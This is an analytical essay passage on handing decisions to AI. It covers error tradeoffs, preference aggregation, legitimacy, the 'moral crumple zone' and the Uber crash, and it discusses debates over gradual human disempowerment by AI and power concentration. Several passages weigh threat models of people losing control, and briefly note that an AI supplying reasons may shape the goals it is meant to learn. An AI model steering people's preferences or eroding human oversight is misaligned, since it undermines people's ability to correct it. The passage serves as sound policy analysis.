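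Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, and a hospital can set its tool in two ways. On the first setting, it misses five bleeds and raises 20 false alarms. On the second, it misses two and raises 80. The first setting is more accurate, with 25 errors instead of 82. The second finds three more bleeds but also raises 60 more false alarms, so it is better if missing a bleed is worse than 20 false alarms. Being skilled at reading scans isn't enough to decide whether it is. A developer who simply maximises accuracy has already made that judgement by counting a missed bleed and a false alarm as equally bad.

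The program that predicted Supreme Court rulings has the same limit. Even perfect accuracy would have shown only that it could predict what the judges would decide. It was trained on their past decisions and had no independent measure of whether those decisions were just.

Supporters of handing over control can reply that a machine could also learn what people want. It might ask thousands of patients how they weigh a missed bleed against a needless scan, and so measure their preferences more accurately than any hospital manager. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests giving everyone an AI that actively represents their political interests, which might serve them better than a politician who meets a few hundred voters.

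This would be better than guessing, but patients disagree. Some would accept 50 false alarms to avoid one missed bleed and others only five, and taxpayers who pay for the extra scans may have another view. The hospital must still decide whose preferences count and how to combine them. People also change their minds when they hear other people's reasons, so a forecast of what they want now can't replace debate. If an AI supplies most of the reasons, it may shape the goals it is supposed to learn, much as the farming analysts adopted an agent's preference when several options were defensible.

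A more modest reply is that people can choose the goals and leave the means to the machine. Britain sets interest rates in roughly this way, with the government choosing an inflation target and the Bank of England deciding which rate will meet it. An AI could take over the Bank's role while the government kept choosing the target. This division is harder to maintain when the goal is vague, because whoever carries out an instruction has to decide what it means. An AI told to "improve public health" would have to decide almost all of that for itself, whereas one given a 2% inflation target would have little to interpret.

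### Who may decide, and who takes the blame

Being able to make better decisions doesn't give someone the right to make them. A consulting firm that could run a town better than its elected council still has no right to take over. Residents can question councillors, vote them out and reverse their decisions, and this gives the council a claim to obedience even when it chooses badly.

Nobody elects the people who set interest rates at the Bank of England, but elected politicians gave them the task and can take it back. An AI could have legitimate authority on the same terms. But those terms may become harder to meet as the expertise gap grows. Outside economists can challenge the Bank's reasoning and tell Parliament when they think it is wrong. If an AI understood the economy better than all of them, Parliament could still dismiss it but would have much less idea when it should.

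A person with no effective control over a harmful decision may take blame that belongs elsewhere. This weakens another argument for keeping a person in charge, which is that somebody should answer for such decisions. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe this misplaced blame. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

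In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at a phone. US investigators also criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency. Prosecutors charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator was at fault, but Uber had assigned one person to watch the road while a machine drove, and psychologists had known for decades that people do this badly.

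Supporters of handing control to the machine see such cases as a reason to remove the nominal overseer. If a company can't point to a tired operator, a court has to examine the company's own decisions. This argument is strong wherever the overseer could not realistically have prevented the harm, but it requires somebody to own the system. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that collects articles, charges subscribers and pays its own bills. It could keep running after every record of its owner had disappeared, leaving anyone it libelled with nobody to sue. Fagan would let the first person to take control of such software become its owner, with a bounty if ownership isn't attractive enough. That would make someone answerable in future, though it might not compensate people the software had already harmed.

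### Many sensible handovers

The discussion so far has treated each handover of control as a separate decision. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that small improvements in AI could together cause people to lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI ever seizes power.

In their account, people influence large institutions explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because institutions need people to function. A government that depends on workers' taxes, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated whatever its leaders think of them. As AI replaces human work and thinking, that reason weakens, and the influence people have through voting and buying may weaken with it.

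A simple example shows how sensible choices could have this result. Suppose 100 public agencies can each hand a task to AI. Each handover gives the agency that makes it 2 units of benefit, but it also leaves the public slightly less able to correct the government, which reduces the benefit to each of the 100 agencies by 0.03 units. Every agency therefore gains 1.97 units by going ahead, whatever the others do. If all of them go ahead, each gains 2 units and loses 3, so each is 1 unit worse off than if none had. The figures are invented, and the dispute is largely about whether real handovers cause a shared loss like this and how large it is.

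The British monarchy is a partial precedent for keeping formal authority while losing effective control. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. But the loss was sometimes sudden or violent. Parliament's side defeated and executed Charles I, and James II fled after an invasion, so the history also supports people who expect an open struggle over power.

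*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that although most people could lose influence, it is unlikely that everyone would. Even if wages disappeared, people would still own companies and land, aligned AI could invest for them, and governments could tax what AI systems earned. The people who run the leading states and AI companies would have truthful AI advisers to warn them of any danger, and because there are few of them, they could probably coordinate. The essay therefore concludes that power will probably become concentrated in a small group, unless the AI is misaligned. Its rough guess is that everyone losing power to well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

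This is a good objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it is less reassuring for people outside the small group. For their income, they would depend on the state to protect their property or share its taxes with them, even though it no longer needed their work. If they lost that income, they couldn't fall back on wages, as someone who loses their savings today can. It is also unclear whom a government's AI would obey. If it served the institution rather than the president or minister in charge, even the leaders might end up approving decisions they had not shaped.

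Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat people as onlookers. The feedback loops they describe all make things worse, and Jedlička thinks they leave out loops that would slow people's loss of power, such as protests, strikes and new laws. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also suggests that the European Union's labour protections may soften the shock of lost jobs, while China's government can restrict AI directly. Jedlička therefore thinks a single worldwide slide into powerlessness is unlikely, and expects countries to follow different paths, possibly with serious conflict.

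Resistance makes a gradual, unnoticed loss of control less likely, but it doesn't ensure that people keep control. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct effect was often short-lived. The machine-breakers also knew what they were fighting, because a power loom visibly replaced a weaver. People who believe they are still making the decisions have less reason to protest.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers one more argument for handing over control now. A gradual problem gives people time to notice it and respond, with much better AI to help them than they have today, so trying to solve it in advance may waste effort. This is persuasive when people can easily undo the handover. If a town lets software plan its bus timetable and passengers complain, it can bring back the old timetable within weeks. The argument is much less persuasive for a tax office whose last experienced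 inspectors retired ten years ago. If its software began to favour certain taxpayers, the office might need the same software to find out, and would have nobody to do the work while engineers repaired it.
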